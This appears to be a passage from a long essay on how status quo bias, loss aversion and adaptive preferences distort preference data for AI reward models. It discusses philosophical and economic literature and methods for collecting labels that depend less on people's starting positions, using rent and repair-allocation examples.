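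Rawls added that expectations create entitlements only when the rules behind them are fair. For example, when the British Parliament voted in 1833 to abolish slavery in most of the empire, it granted £20 million to slave owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved. The owners had relied on the law for generations, yet few people would now say that this gave them the better claim to compensation. A landlord's expectation of $900 may likewise deserve respect, but only if the rules behind it were reasonably fair. A record of the rents that labellers preferred doesn't show whether those rules were fair.

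### Keeping what has value

The socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, argues for a bias towards keeping something valuable even when something more valuable could replace it. A person can value an old college as the particular thing it is, or because of their own connection to it. Cohen also suggests that people should accept some things as given instead of treating everything as material to improve.

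Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book that contains Cohen's essay, expresses the bias as a rule. If x is the value of an existing thing, y is the value of its replacement and Δ(x) is the extra weight that x gets for already existing, then the replacement is justified only if

y − x > Δ(x).

Bader points out that a mistake can stop looking like one once somebody has made it. Suppose an old building is worth 10 and existing buildings get an extra weight of 3, so the old building counts as 13. The council should replace it with a building worth 14, but not with one worth 12. If the council mistakenly builds the one worth 12, that building gets the extra weight and counts as 15. The council should then refuse the building worth 14, which it should have chosen in the first place.

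Bader also asks whether there should be a matching bias against existing things that are bad. If that bias subtracted 3, a situation worth −10 would count as −13, and replacing it with one worth −12 would seem like an improvement. The new situation would then count as −15, so replacing it with one worth −14 would seem like an improvement too. A series of such apparent improvements could make things steadily worse.

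Other philosophers have tried to keep Cohen's intuition without this extra weight. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that people who judge actions by their results can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting historical significance as part of a thing's value. A new college with better rooms would still lack the old one's history.

Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, notes that people become attached to the things in their lives, including things of no special value, and that breaking these attachments is painful. Quigley thinks some attachment is justified because someone who is always looking for an improvement may be less happy than someone who is content. On this account, attachment can also be excessive, as when someone puts up with a bad relationship because it is familiar.

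The philosopher Jacob Nebel argues that status quo bias is sometimes fully rational. One of his examples is the Coca-Cola Company's 1985 decision to replace its classic formula with a sweeter one. The new drink had done much better in blind taste tests, but customers reacted badly. They may have wanted to keep the drink they already had, a preference that a blind test could not measure.

These arguments apply much better to a tenant's home than to a landlord's last $50 of rent. People cherish particular homes, colleges and perhaps soft drinks, but dollars are interchangeable. Even the students who would not part with their mugs traded tokens freely. Cohen also held that injustice has no value to conserve, so the bias he defended would not justify keeping an unjust distribution just because it exists.

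### If a coin flip can reverse a preference

Most students in Knetsch's experiment kept whichever object they had been given, a mug or chocolate. The experimenter had decided who got what, so the students' attachment to their mugs was no evidence that mugs were better than chocolate. Critics of the status quo draw the same conclusion about larger endowments. If a landlord and a tenant would each defend the other's position after swapping places, their present views are weak evidence of which rent is fair.

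A defender of attachment can reply that people love many things that came to them by chance. People who love their hometown would probably have loved a different town if they had grown up there, but this does not make their love a mistake. The argument is more convincing for a town than for a mug a student has owned for a few minutes.

Even if attachment is a value, that does not justify how a reward model treats it. A household's attachment to its own electricity package may give that household a reason to keep it, but it gives other households no reason to switch. A reward model trained mostly on households with reliable service would still score the reliable package well above the cheaper one for everyone, including households attached to the cheaper one. Most of that gap is an error if attachment is a bias, and the gap is still wrong for the households with outages if attachment is a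 value. To honour attachment, a system would have to know what each user already had.

Giving weight to attachment also becomes harder to defend when one person's gain is another's loss. Charité and colleagues note that giving weight to a richer person's reference point harms someone who is already worse off. In the earlier example with two strangers, doing so left the poorer one with less than an equal share. Rich people have more to lose, although loss aversion can also protect poor people, for instance from a benefit cut.

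Charité and colleagues also note that reference points can make social mobility look harmful. Suppose two children grow up in homes with $200 and $400 a month, become used to those amounts, and swap incomes as adults. On Tversky and Kahneman's scale, the rise of $200 is worth about 106 and the fall about −238. A planner who added these values would count the swap as a large net harm, even though society still has one person on $200 and one on $400. Political philosophers usually see such mobility as a sign of equal opportunity.

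### Two pension reforms

How much depends on this judgement in practice? Reck and Seibold (2023), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, answer by treating it as a switch in a formula. A person's welfare is

u(x) + y + π v(x, r),

where x is the amount of some good, u(x) is its ordinary value, y is the money left for other things, and v(x, r) is the feeling of gain or loss relative to the reference point r. People always choose as if v matters. The planner sets π to 1 if the feeling is a genuine preference and to 0 if it is a bias.

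Reck and Seibold applied the formula to retirement in Germany, with leisure as the good. For workers born in 1946, the "normal" retirement age was 65. About 30 times as many retired in the month they reached that age as a smooth pattern would predict, even though the pension rules rewarded working longer. Reck and Seibold conclude that people treat the normal age as a reference point and experience work beyond it as a loss of leisure.

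They then simulated two reforms that each delayed retirement by an average of four and a half months. One raised the normal retirement age to 66, with the pension cuts that usually accompany such a change. The other raised the pension bonus from 6 to 10.4 per cent for each year of work after the normal age.

| Average effect per worker | Normal age raised to 66 | Bonus raised to 10.4% |
|---|---|---|
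| Pension system's finances | +€10,017 | −€1,741 |
| Worker's spending | +€571 | +€12,147 |
| Burden of extra work | −€2,950 | −€2,187 |
| **Total if the feeling of loss is a bias** | **+€7,638** | **+€8,219** |
| Change in the feeling of loss | +€1,111 | −€8,743 |
| **Total if the feeling of loss is a preference** | **+€8,749** | **−€523** |

If the feeling of loss is a bias, workers retire too early and a larger bonus helps correct the mistake. The best bonus is then 20.4 per cent. If the feeling is a preference, the bonus pays workers to do something they have good reason to dislike, and the best bonus is 7.8 per cent. The workers and their choices are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from whether the planner treats the feeling as a bias or a preference.

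Raising the normal retirement age increases total welfare whether loss aversion is a bias or a preference. If loss aversion is a bias, the change corrects early retirement, and if it is a preference, fewer months of work feel like a loss. Reck and Seibold prove that, under fairly broad conditions, the planner's judgement on this question does not affect whether moving a reference point helps or harms, although it does affect by how much. People who disagree about loss aversion can therefore still agree on some policies.

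However, the totals don't show who benefits. Under the first reform, the average worker is worse off on either judgement, and the gain goes to the pension system. In the model, an extra euro has the same value for everyone, so someone who cares about the distribution between rich and poor would need to add that concern separately.

The simplest version of the model also implies that lower reference points are always at least as good. Taken literally, this means the normal retirement age should be as high as possible. Reck and Seibold treat this as a warning about simple models. In slides from 2025, they estimate that about 13 per cent of the workers clustered at the normal age would otherwise have retired earlier, which suggests that some were trying to avoid a loss of income. Allowing for such losses limits how far the age should rise, and in the version published in 2026, they claim benefits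 only for local increases.

The same logic would reward an AI system for teaching people to expect less. A tenant who came to see a damp flat as normal would no longer feel the damp as a loss, so a planner who counted feelings of loss would record an improvement.

### Learning to want less

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster uses the fable of the fox that decides the grapes it cannot reach are sour to explain adaptive preferences. These preferences form unintentionally when an option is out of reach. Elster distinguishes them from preferences formed by deliberately learning to be content with little, or by learning from experience. Someone who has lived in both the city and the country and prefers the country should still prefer it after moving back to the city. If the preference changes with every move, it probably depends on what is available. Elster asks why a social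 arrangement should be judged by how well it satisfies people's wants when it may have shaped those wants.

Sen cited a 1944 survey, taken near Calcutta the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5 per cent of widowers but only 2.5 per cent of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health. He attributed the gap to widows having learned to expect little and not to complain, rather than to better health. These were reports about health, not preferences, and some widows may have known they were ill but kept quiet. Either way, someone using the answers to decide where to send doctors would have made the same decision.

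In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, India, who were badly malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. She reports that they did not seem angry about this or think of their conditions as unhealthy until they took part in a government programme. Afterwards, they began to demand clean water, electricity and visits from health workers. A survey before the programme would have recorded little demand for the things they later demanded.

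Acting on stated wants can make this kind of deprivation worse. Suppose a landlord's AI system allocates a repair budget according to how strongly tenants ask for repairs. The money will go to tenants who still expect their heating to work, and those who no longer expect it will spend another winter getting used to the cold. People who adapt in this way ask for less of what they lack, which pushes the recorded preferences towards the existing distribution. Loss aversion has the same effect because it makes people cling to what they have.

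People who benefit from an unequal arrangement can also use this reasoning to defend it. Charité and colleagues cite the economist Gunnar Myrdal, who studied race relations in the United States in the 1940s. White Southerners told Myrdal that Black people were used to living on little and were "satisfied with less", while people who had "seen better days" suffered more from poverty. Myrdal found this argument widespread in private, even among educated people, but rare in respectable print.

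The argument's factual claim was doubtful, since well over a million Black Southerners had left the region since 1910. Even if the claim had been true, the argument would have been bad, because expectations lowered by a history of oppression would have been a further harm to these people, not a reason to give them less.

Correcting for adaptation is also risky. Circumstances shape everyone's preferences, so a system that may override any preference shaped by circumstances may override almost anything. In practice, it would probably override the preferences of poor people, because researchers rarely describe a rich person's expectation of luxury as an adaptation. The philosopher Uma Narayan, in *Minds of Their Own* (2002), discusses women in a Sufi community in Delhi who wore veils and lived in partial seclusion. They took into account both what they disliked about these practices and what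 they valued. An outsider who attributed their choices to adaptation would have missed this reasoning.

Nussbaum answers the charge of paternalism by arguing that governments should give people real options without making them use those options. A person with enough food, for example, may still choose to fast. An AI adviser could follow this principle by telling a tenant about a heating grant they hadn't asked about, then letting them decide whether to apply. This works well for information, which is easy to share. It helps less with a limited repair budget, because somebody still has to decide how much a warm flat is worth to a tenant who says the cold is fine.

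### Leaving things alone is also a choice

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that it is not neutral to accept people's present positions and preferences as they are, as a developer might do to avoid these disputes. His main example in *Lochner's Legacy* (1987) is a 1905 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down a New York law that limited bakers to 60 hours of work a week. On Sunstein's reading, the judges treated the existing distribution of property and bargaining power as natural, so they saw changing it, but not leaving it alone, as taking sides. But the bakery owners' position already depended on property and contract laws that the state had made and enforced.

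In 1937, the US Supreme Court upheld a minimum wage for women and described the absence of one as "a subsidy for unconscionable employers". The judges had changed the baseline to one where workers are entitled to a living wage. Under that baseline, an employer who pays less takes something from them, and the taxpayers who support those workers cover part of the employer's costs.

In *Endogenous Preferences, Environmental Law* (1993), Sunstein connects this argument to the endowment effect. If owning a right makes people value it more, a government cannot decide who should have the right just by asking how much people value it, because the answers depend on who already has it. The hunters in the survey Knetsch cites wanted about four times as much to accept the loss of a duck habitat as they would pay to save it. An official who uses the amount they would pay treats the habitat as something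 the hunters must buy, while one who uses the amount they would accept treats it as already theirs.

Sunstein's argument shows that keeping the existing distribution needs a justification, but it doesn't rule one out. Protecting stable expectations might be one. Using equal shares as the baseline needs a justification too.

A similar problem arises in research on AI systems that can change the preferences they serve. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) discusses a cautious rule from Carroll and colleagues, which accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction under every preference being considered. Inaction always passes this test, and Kanwal and Tran expect the rule to recommend it often. A rule meant to avoid favouring any of a person's possible preferences would therefore tend to favour the status quo.

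### Alternatives to satisfying preferences

Gabriel proposes looking for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse as fair. A developer would then ask which rent rule landlords and tenants could both accept, instead of which reply won the most comparisons. This makes it harder for the larger group of labellers to decide the outcome just because it is larger, but developers still need a fair way to find out what people would accept.

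*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticizes the idea that alignment means matching people's preferences. People form preferences from their values and reasons, and a single score discards those reasons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, which the people it affects would negotiate and agree on. Such standards could help determine how much weight to give someone's attachment to their current position. An adviser working for a tenant might reasonably give great weight to the tenant's attachment to a flat, while an assistant to a rent tribunal might have to weigh it against the interests of people looking for a home.

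But the negotiators would start from unequal positions. A landlord with ten flats can wait longer for an agreement than a tenant whose lease ends on Friday, and the side that can wait usually gets better terms. Without rules to offset this, such as a veil of ignorance, the standards could reproduce the inequality they were meant for judging.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, object to negotiated standards for a different reason. They argue that many sincere and widely shared preferences damage the societies that hold them, so a fair procedure could still endorse harmful values. They would align AI with what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they want, rather than what they reward in the moment. For example, people say they want honest answers but often give higher ratings to answers that agree with them.

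Their proposal sets a minimum standard that no group's preferences can override. The system should try to be competent, which means solving the user's actual problem, but only in ways that are accurate, honest and lawful. Developers would test accuracy against facts and forecasts, and competence against results, without relying on labellers' approval. Above this minimum, the system could adapt to different cultures and values.

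This would prevent some errors caused by starting position. An accurate system would tell a tenant that similar flats now rent for $800, even if the tenant was happy to pay $900. But Kazeev and Phan let the user's goal determine what counts as success, so if a tenant had learned to want very little, a system that helped them get very little would still count as successful. Disputes over what the rent ought to be would mostly be among the questions they leave open to different values, and starting positions would influence those answers again. The requirement to be lawful also starts from existing property rules, although they say they do not assume every law is just.

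Kanwal and Tran focus on how preferences form. They argue that immediate wants, practical goals, a sense of identity and deeper values can conflict within one person, and that all of these change through experience, including experience with AI. They therefore want limits on how a system may influence people, as well as on what it does for them. One limit concerns regret. Let D be how dissatisfied a person would be with everything that happened, judged by the preferences they hold at the end. A system's behaviour is acceptable only if

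D ≤ ε,

where ε is the amount of dissatisfaction that the designers allow.

This would rule out a system that persuaded people to make choices they later regretted, but on its own it would not rule out adaptation. A tenant who had come to accept a cold flat would look back without regret, so D would be low. Kanwal and Tran also propose other limits, including protection against manipulation and a requirement to leave people more capable of pursuing their own ends. They cite feminist and critical race scholars who reject taking preferences at face value where there is structural inequality. A limit based on what people are able to do seems more likely to rule out cases like the tenant's than one based on regret.

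The framework is a sketch without experiments, and the preferences and wellbeing in its formulas cannot be observed directly. Designers would also have to choose ε, and a landlord and a tenant could easily disagree about how much regret a rent adviser should be allowed to cause.

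## How can preferences be collected so that starting position distorts them less?

Even after deciding how far an AI system should respect people's attachment to what they have, a developer needs to know how much that attachment affects the data. For example, labellers who choose a $900 rent might have chosen $800 if the rent had started there. To find out, the developer can collect more than one set of answers, changing the question, the starting point or the information that labellers see.

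### Varying the starting point at random

The easiest method is to randomize which option a form presents as current, where a slider starts, or which object a person holds first, so that no single starting point biases every answer in the same direction. This is easy to do on a form, but real endowments have to be small, since a developer can assign mugs at random but not tenancies.

Splitting people evenly between two versions of a question with different defaults doesn't remove the effect of the defaults. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, point out that it moves the average towards 50 per cent, because half of the people who follow the default end up on each side whatever they want. At one American company, 49.1 per cent of new employees joined the pension plan when they had to sign up, and 85.9 per cent did when they had to opt out, which gives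 an average of 67.5 per cent. But Goldin and Reck estimate that 77.7 per cent of employees whose decision did not depend on the default wanted to join.

The preferences of people who choose consistently can be estimated without seeing anyone choose under both defaults. Suppose a company asks customers for permission to use their data, and 40 per cent agree when they have to opt in, but 65 per cent agree when they have to opt out. The 40 per cent who opt in are going against the default, so they would presumably agree under either one. The 35 per cent who opt out would presumably also refuse under either. So 75 per cent of customers choose consistently, and about 53 per cent of those (40/75) prefer to share their data. The other 25 per cent follow the default, so their choices don't show what they prefer.

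In general, if a share a of people choose an option when the default is against it and a share b choose it when the default favours it, then

share of consistent people who prefer it = a / (a + 1 − b).

The share of all people who prefer it must lie between a and b. The last row of the table shows the same calculation for Knetsch's students, treating their starting object as the default.

| Option | Chosen against the default (a) | Chosen with the default (b) | Consistent people | Share of consistent people who prefer it |
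|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing data (invented figures) | 40% | 65% | 75% | 53% |
| Joining the pension plan | 49.1% | 85.9% | 63.2% | 77.7% |
| Taking the mug | 10% | 89% | 21% | 48% |

The pension figures show that at least about half of the employees wanted to join. The mug figures show only that somewhere between 10 and 89 per cent of students preferred the mug. Knetsch could narrow this range only because he had a third class that started with nothing.

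The calculation assumes that chance, or something close to it, decides who sees which version. It also assumes that the default pushes everyone it affects in the same direction. If a few people reject whatever the default is, the estimate moves towards 50 per cent. Finally, it assumes that people who choose the same option under either default really prefer it, which fails when some other bias affects both versions. For example, a tenant who no longer expects a warm flat might turn down new heating under either default, and the method would count this as a true preference.

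Finally, the default must not affect what people want. Someone who chooses hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer is being consistent, because the season changes what they want. Goldin and Reck list the reference point as a possible mere frame, but treating it as one takes a side in the dispute over attachment.

Even when all four assumptions hold, people who resist defaults may want different things from people who follow them. In the pension data, groups with a higher proportion of consistent employees also had a higher proportion who wanted to join. After adjusting for pay, age, sex and race, Goldin and Reck estimate that 71 per cent of inconsistent employees and 75 per cent of all employees wanted to join. If people instead follow the default when they care little about the outcome, the estimates fall to 56 per cent of inconsistent employees and 69 per cent of all employees.

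A developer can learn more by making some people less sensitive to the default, perhaps by simplifying the form or giving them more time. Suppose that, with a simpler form, 45 per cent of customers share their data when they have to opt in and 50 per cent when they have to opt out. Then 95 per cent of customers make the same choice under either default, up from 75 per cent. The proportion who share under both defaults has risen only from 40 to 45 per cent, so just a quarter of the newly consistent customers want to share. This works only if the simpler form changes how carefully people choose and not what they want.

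### Can consistency checks clean the data?

Most preference datasets don't ask the same person the same thing twice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) examines two that contain repeated or very similar items. In one, people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were, on a scale from 0 to 100. When two requests meant the same thing but used different words, the same person's scores differed by more than 30 points about one time in six. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Only three pairs of requests had the same meaning, so the rate could be quite different for requests on other subjects.

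Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating some items, varying their wording and randomizing their order. Doing this for every item would be expensive, but they think even a small repeated subset could be informative.

Using the results to remove raters is riskier. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of requests. Such filtering might remove noise or people with a more permissive view. Adjusting for the difference would be hard, because demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether the filtering produces better reward models.

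Consistency checks also miss any effect of position that stays the same across a person's answers. For example, a landlord who judges every rent rule from a landlord's position will pass all the checks.

### Asking from both sides

A developer who needs prices can ask some people for their willingness to accept (WTA) and others for their willingness to pay (WTP). The gap between the two shows how much the valuation depends on who starts with the right. Asking different people prevents someone's first answer from influencing their second, but it requires twice as many respondents. Income also still limits what people can pay, and many people still refuse to name a price for a loss.

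It is tempting to combine the two prices into one. In the standard loss-aversion model, WTA is λG and WTP is G/λ, so multiplying them cancels λ and

G = √(WTA × WTP).

G would be about $508 for the hunters who would pay $247 to save a duck habitat but wanted $1,044 to accept its loss. The Canadian mug experiments can be used to check this formula, because the choosers, who had no mug to lose, provide a separate estimate of G.

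| Experiment | G from owners' and buyers' prices | What choosers said |
|---|---|---|
| Simon Fraser University | $4.52 | $3.12 |
| University of British Columbia | $3.74 | $3.50 |

The formula works well in one experiment, but its estimate is 45 per cent too high in the other. The American lottery-ticket surveys also found little evidence that loss aversion causes the price gap, which is another reason not to rely on the formula. It seems better to report both prices and, where possible, to ask choosers as well.

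Wording can be balanced in a similar way. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes an experiment about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Among respondents told that a programme would save 200 people, 72 per cent chose it over a gamble with the same average outcome. Among those told that 400 people would die under the same programme, 22 per cent chose it. Averaging the two versions gives 47 per cent, which looks like an evenly divided public, but by Goldin and Reck's calculation only half of the respondents would have given the same answer to both.

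A developer can also balance advantage and disadvantage frames by showing each to half of the labellers or by putting both in one question. Including both is fairer to each labeller, but only splitting the labellers shows how much the wording changes their answers.

Another approach is to have people choose between two new options instead of asking whether they would change what they have. This removes the label "current", but people may still compare both options with what they are used to, as the participants who imagined leaving a training job did. It also leaves out the burden of changing. A tenant might think a flat across town is better and still not want to move there, so it helps to ask separately which outcome is better and whether the change is worth making.

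### Hiding positions from labellers

A developer can put labellers behind a veil of ignorance by asking them to imagine an equal chance of each position, which costs little, or by running a small game in which a random draw decides their payment after they choose. The harvesting game suggests that people are more likely to keep to choices made this way. However, some of the support for the worst-off is probably insurance against a bad draw, and labellers can still see the existing distribution.

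A developer could hide the existing distribution too. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* (Hertwig, Herzog and Kozyreva, 2023) connects the veil of ignorance with deliberate ignorance, the choice not to seek available information. For example, orchestras that had musicians audition behind a screen hired more women. Similarly, a labeller who doesn't know the current rent can't favour it for being current. The $20 experiment doesn't show how well hiding the distribution would work, because choosers always knew the starting amounts and only the strangers' knowledge varied.

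Hidden information can still affect a judgement through a proxy, which is other information that tends to go with it. A labeller who sees a postcode, for example, may guess the rent. Hertwig and colleagues describe an American health care algorithm that did not use patients' race but measured illness by past medical costs. Hospitals and doctors had spent less on Black patients, who had less access to care, so the algorithm gave them lower risk scores than equally ill White patients. A housing system that measured need by the number of past repair requests would similarly underestimate the needs of tenants who had stopped asking.

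Hiding information can also make a decision less fair. Women released before trial reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a risk assessment that ignores gender overestimates the risk from women and keeps more of them in jail. Similarly, a labeller who doesn't know that a family has relied on a benefit for ten years can't consider how much cutting it would disrupt their lives.

Labellers could answer each question twice, first without seeing the current distribution and then after seeing it. Hertwig and colleagues report that people who see an adviser's estimate before making their own tend to shift their own toward it, and then trust the adviser too much because the two estimates agree. The first answer avoids that particular anchor, and the second can take into account the disruption a change would cause. The drawback is that each item takes longer.

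### Recording positions for the developer

Labellers may do better without some information about starting positions, but the developer needs that information to adjust for the effects of those positions. If a dataset records whether each labeller rents, owns or lets property, the developer can fit separate scores for each group or change how much each group counts. The developer must still make assumptions about how the groups' biases compare to separate an option's true value from the extra value labellers give it because they already have it.

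Reweighting answers makes the result less precise. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers come from people who already have a service and 100 from people who don't. To give the groups equal influence, each answer from the smaller group has to count nine times, which makes the result only about as precise as one from 360 equally weighted answers. Reweighting also doesn't remove people's attachment to their starting position from the data. It only changes how much each group's attachment counts.

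Weights can't correct for a circumstance that all the labellers share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that checking whether labellers agree won't reveal the resulting bias either, because a shared influence makes them agree more. If every labeller rents a small flat and works for the same contractor, the developer has to recruit people in other circumstances.

Records of income and housing also create a privacy risk. European data protection law limits the collection of personal data to what is necessary for its purpose, and broad categories such as "rents" or "owns" will often be enough.

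### Would a change in the other direction be better?

A developer can also ask labellers to justify their preference for the status quo. Bostrom and Ord designed their reversal test for debates about human enhancement, such as whether safely raising people's intelligence would have bad consequences overall. Anyone who thinks it would is asked whether lowering intelligence would be bad too. If they say yes, their answers imply that the present level is better than slightly higher or lower ones. That would be a remarkable coincidence, since most possible levels are not better than those on either side, so they need to explain why it is true. If they can't, Bostrom and Ord suspect status quo bias.

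To apply the test to rent, a researcher would ask a labeller who rejects a cut from $900 to $850 whether a rise to $950 would be better. A labeller who rejects both may have a good reason. For instance, the lease may promise $900, or a change in either direction might cost more to arrange than it is worth. Bostrom and Ord accept transition costs as a possible defence and give the example of the United States not adopting the metric system. They add that people easily exaggerate these costs, which occur once, while the benefits last.

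Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test is meant to deal with such defences. Suppose a poison enters the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain for years. A safe gene therapy could permanently raise intelligence by just enough to compensate. Most people would use the therapy. Years later, the poison starts to disappear, so people will become more intelligent than they were originally. Should they poison the water again to stay as they are? If that seems absurd, the higher intelligence is apparently worth having, and they conclude that the therapy would have been good even without the poison.

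The test contrasts two ideas of the status quo, the current level of intelligence and whatever happens if nobody intervenes. This exposes a conflict between judgements, but it can't always show which of them is wrong. If someone refuses to poison the water partly from omission bias, the refusal is weaker evidence that higher intelligence is better.

Bostrom and Ord note that if someone is at the average level of welfare, making that person either better or worse off increases inequality. A labeller who wants to keep an equal division can therefore have a good reason to reject changes in both directions. Someone who wants to keep a 70–30 division can't give this reason, because moving towards 50–50 would reduce inequality.

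The test doesn't detect self-interest, since a tenant who always wants lower rent will pass. It also takes time, because labellers must give reasons and somebody must judge them. Bostrom and Ord support the test with arguments and examples, but they did not check whether its questions change people's answers.

### Teaching labellers to fit the model

The methods described so far try to separate what people want from the effect of their starting position. A developer could instead change how people answer so that their answers fit the learning algorithm. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tests three ways of doing this with a delivery game. Players lose points for moving the van, gain one point for each coin, gain 50 for reaching the destination and lose 50 for hitting a sheep. Participants learned these rules, then compared short clips of the van's movements.

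The researchers wanted people to judge the clips by one of three measures. Knox and colleagues had earlier compared two of them, collected reward and regret. The third, the change in expected return, combines the collected reward with how much the van's prospects improve or worsen over the clip. It is the same as regret unless chance affects the van's movements.

The first intervention showed people each clip's collected reward or regret beside the clip. A developer can do this only if they already know the reward function, so this intervention tested whether people could be influenced at all. The second taught people to calculate collected reward or regret and let them practise with feedback. The third changed only the question. It asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage judgements by collected reward, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage judgements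 by regret, instead of asking which path people preferred.

Two follow-up experiments made the task harder. One trained people in the delivery game and then had them judge clips from a different game. The other added tunnels that sent the van to a random place. It asked some people which path they would "prefer to start with", to draw their attention to where the van ended up.

| Intervention | Intended measure | People with and without it | Did answers move towards the measure? | Did the learned reward improve? |
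|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the measure | Collected reward | 39 and 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Displaying the measure | Regret | 43 and 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Collected reward | 10 and 10 | Yes | No, it got worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 and 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | Collected reward | 10 and 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | Regret | 10 and 10 | No | Yes |
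| New question | Collected reward | 9 and 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| New question | Regret | 9 and 9 | Not significantly | Yes |
| New question, game with tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 and 10 | Not significantly | Yes |
| New question, game with tunnels | Regret | 10 and 10 | Not significantly | Mixed |

The last column shows whether the learned reward led to near-perfect play more often. The researchers judged this from graphs, without a significance test.

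People's answers were easy to influence. When people learned to judge by collected reward, their answers matched that model more closely but produced a worse reward function. The researchers attribute this to the weakness described earlier, that comparisons based on collected reward can fail to show whether the van should hurry or stay out forever. In the tunnel game, the question meant to get people to judge by change in expected return significantly shifted them towards judging by regret instead.

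People who were trained to calculate regret and then had to learn a second game reported more trouble concentrating, which the researchers suspect was due to fatigue. Training also had less room to help, because people already leaned towards regret without it. The samples were small, and the researchers excluded 19 of 49 people from the main training experiment and 33 of 60 from the main question experiment for poor understanding or attention.

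The larger concern is that people trained to fit a model may stop reporting things they care about. In the delivery game, the researchers could check the learned reward against the right answer because everyone had learned the same payoffs. There is no such answer for a rent rule. If a developer trained labellers to ignore what tenants currently pay, the labellers' answers would fit a model without reference points much better. But the developer couldn't tell whether the labellers had overcome a bias or had stopped mentioning the disruption that a higher rent would cause.

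A small study in *Residual Reward Models* (2025) suggests that preferences can be worth keeping even when they conflict with the scores raters are shown. Five volunteers compared clips of robots and could see how much reward each clip had earned, as a guide for close cases. In some comparisons, most of them still preferred the clip with less reward, because high-scoring movements can look clumsy or indirect. Training the volunteers to follow the number would have removed this sign that the reward was missing something.

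The delivery study acknowledges that interfaces and training affect which parts of people's values become "legible to the learning algorithm", and suggests collecting separate datasets that each encourage a different kind of judgement. A developer collecting preferences about rents could ask some labellers to judge only the final rents and others to judge the change, then keep the two sets of answers separate.

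### Rewriting a question about repairs

Suppose a housing association wants an AI system to help plan repairs on two estates, and asks labellers this:

> Our repair crew currently spends 70 hours a week on Northfield and 30 on Southfield. Should we take 20 hours away from Northfield's tenants and give them to Southfield's?

The question presents 70–30 as the status quo and describes the alternative as a loss for Northfield. It doesn't mention how much work either estate needs. Labellers who rent from the association may also be thinking of their own boilers. A better version drops the current division and adds a measure of need:

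> A repair crew has 100 hours a week for two estates with the same number of homes. Inspectors found 60 urgent faults on Northfield and 40 on Southfield. Is it better to spend 50 hours on each estate, or 70 on Northfield and 30 on Southfield?

The fault counts come from an inspection, not from tenants' requests. The developer should randomize the order of the plans and which estate has more faults. Half of the labellers could answer as if they were equally likely to live on either estate. The form should record whether each labeller depends on a landlord for repairs.

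This version still has baselines. It doesn't say what the crew does now, so labellers may treat every hour as unclaimed. The equal number of homes suggests equal shares, while the faults suggest a 60–40 split, halfway between the two plans. If the faults were left out, labellers would have to guess at the need, so the question still wouldn't be neutral.

The developer can therefore vary the baseline openly. Each labeller reads about an imaginary association, so none of the versions is a lie, and sees one of three extra sentences chosen at random:

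> The crew has not started work yet.
>
> The crew currently spends 50 hours on each estate.
>
> The crew currently spends 70 hours on Northfield and 30 on Southfield.

Suppose 65 per cent of labellers choose equal hours when the crew is new, 72 per cent when equal hours are the current plan, and 48 per cent when a 70–30 split is. Under Goldin and Reck's method, 76 per cent of labellers would choose the same plan whichever was current, and 63 per cent of that group prefer equal hours. Researchers could then ask labellers who want to keep 70–30 a reversal question, such as whether 80–20 would be even better.

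The developer should keep the extra sentence in the prompt when training the reward model. The model can then learn that the answer depends on the current plan, instead of averaging over a difference that is missing from its input. The developer still has to decide how the finished system should advise a real association, which always has a current plan. The system could take that plan into account, or it could first answer as if the crew were new and then list the drawbacks of changing the plan. Either way, the developer should tell the association which baseline the advice uses.

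All of these versions also keep the 100 hours fixed, so a labeller who thinks the association should hire a second crew cannot say so.
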